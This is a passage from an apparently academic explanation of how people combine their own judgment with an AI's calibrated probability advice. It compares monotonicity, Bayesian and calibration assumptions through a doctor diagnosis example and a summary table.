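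However, the past data must cover the displays that the software might choose, whereas Agarwal and colleagues can predict the accuracy of a display that nobody has seen. The guarantee also holds only if people respond to each display as they did in the data. This is doubtful for new users, since people who receive immediate feedback can change how they read an AI's figures within 50 rounds. And if every policy on the list is poor, the result is guaranteed only to be close to the best of them.

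### Where monotonicity fits

Monotonicity is a weaker assumption than Bayes' rule when calibrated advice is conditionally independent of the person's own information. Without that independence, even a Bayesian may violate monotonicity. Suppose an AI takes over the first doctor's test in the two-marker example and gives calibrated advice of 40% or 60%. A doctor who finds no second marker starts at 60%, and should become certain the patient is ill if the AI says 40% and certain the patient is healthy if it says 60%. This doctor also satisfies conversation calibration, because every reply is correct. The best monotone policy would treat everyone except patients for whom the AI's advice and the doctor's starting probability are both 40%. It would be right 84% of the time, compared with 100% for the Bayesian doctor.

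The next table shows which assumptions each of two people satisfies. The first is an informed Bayesian, who knows how their own information, the AI's figures and the outcome are related. The second ignores the AI, even though it has useful new information.

| Assumption | Informed Bayesian satisfies it? | Person who ignores the AI satisfies it? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule and a common prior | Yes | No | Agreement after exchanging probabilities |
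| Conversation calibration | Yes | No | Agreement in most cases, with better accuracy |
| Monotone responses | Always, if the AI is aligned with them | Yes | Some monotone policy is close to the best, if alignment is good |
| Accuracy depends only on the probability conveyed | If their information is independent of the AI's | If their information is independent of the AI's | Predicted accuracy for untested displays |
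| Stable responses to each display | Yes | Yes | Close to the best policy on a chosen list |

Assuming monotonicity is most useful before anyone has used the AI. A hospital can already measure alignment at that stage, which shows whether doctors who respond monotonically could use the advice well. The hospital can't yet tell whether its doctors will be too cautious or too trusting. Once doctors have made enough decisions after seeing the AI's figures, the hospital can measure their accuracy at each figure and no longer has to assume that they respond monotonically.
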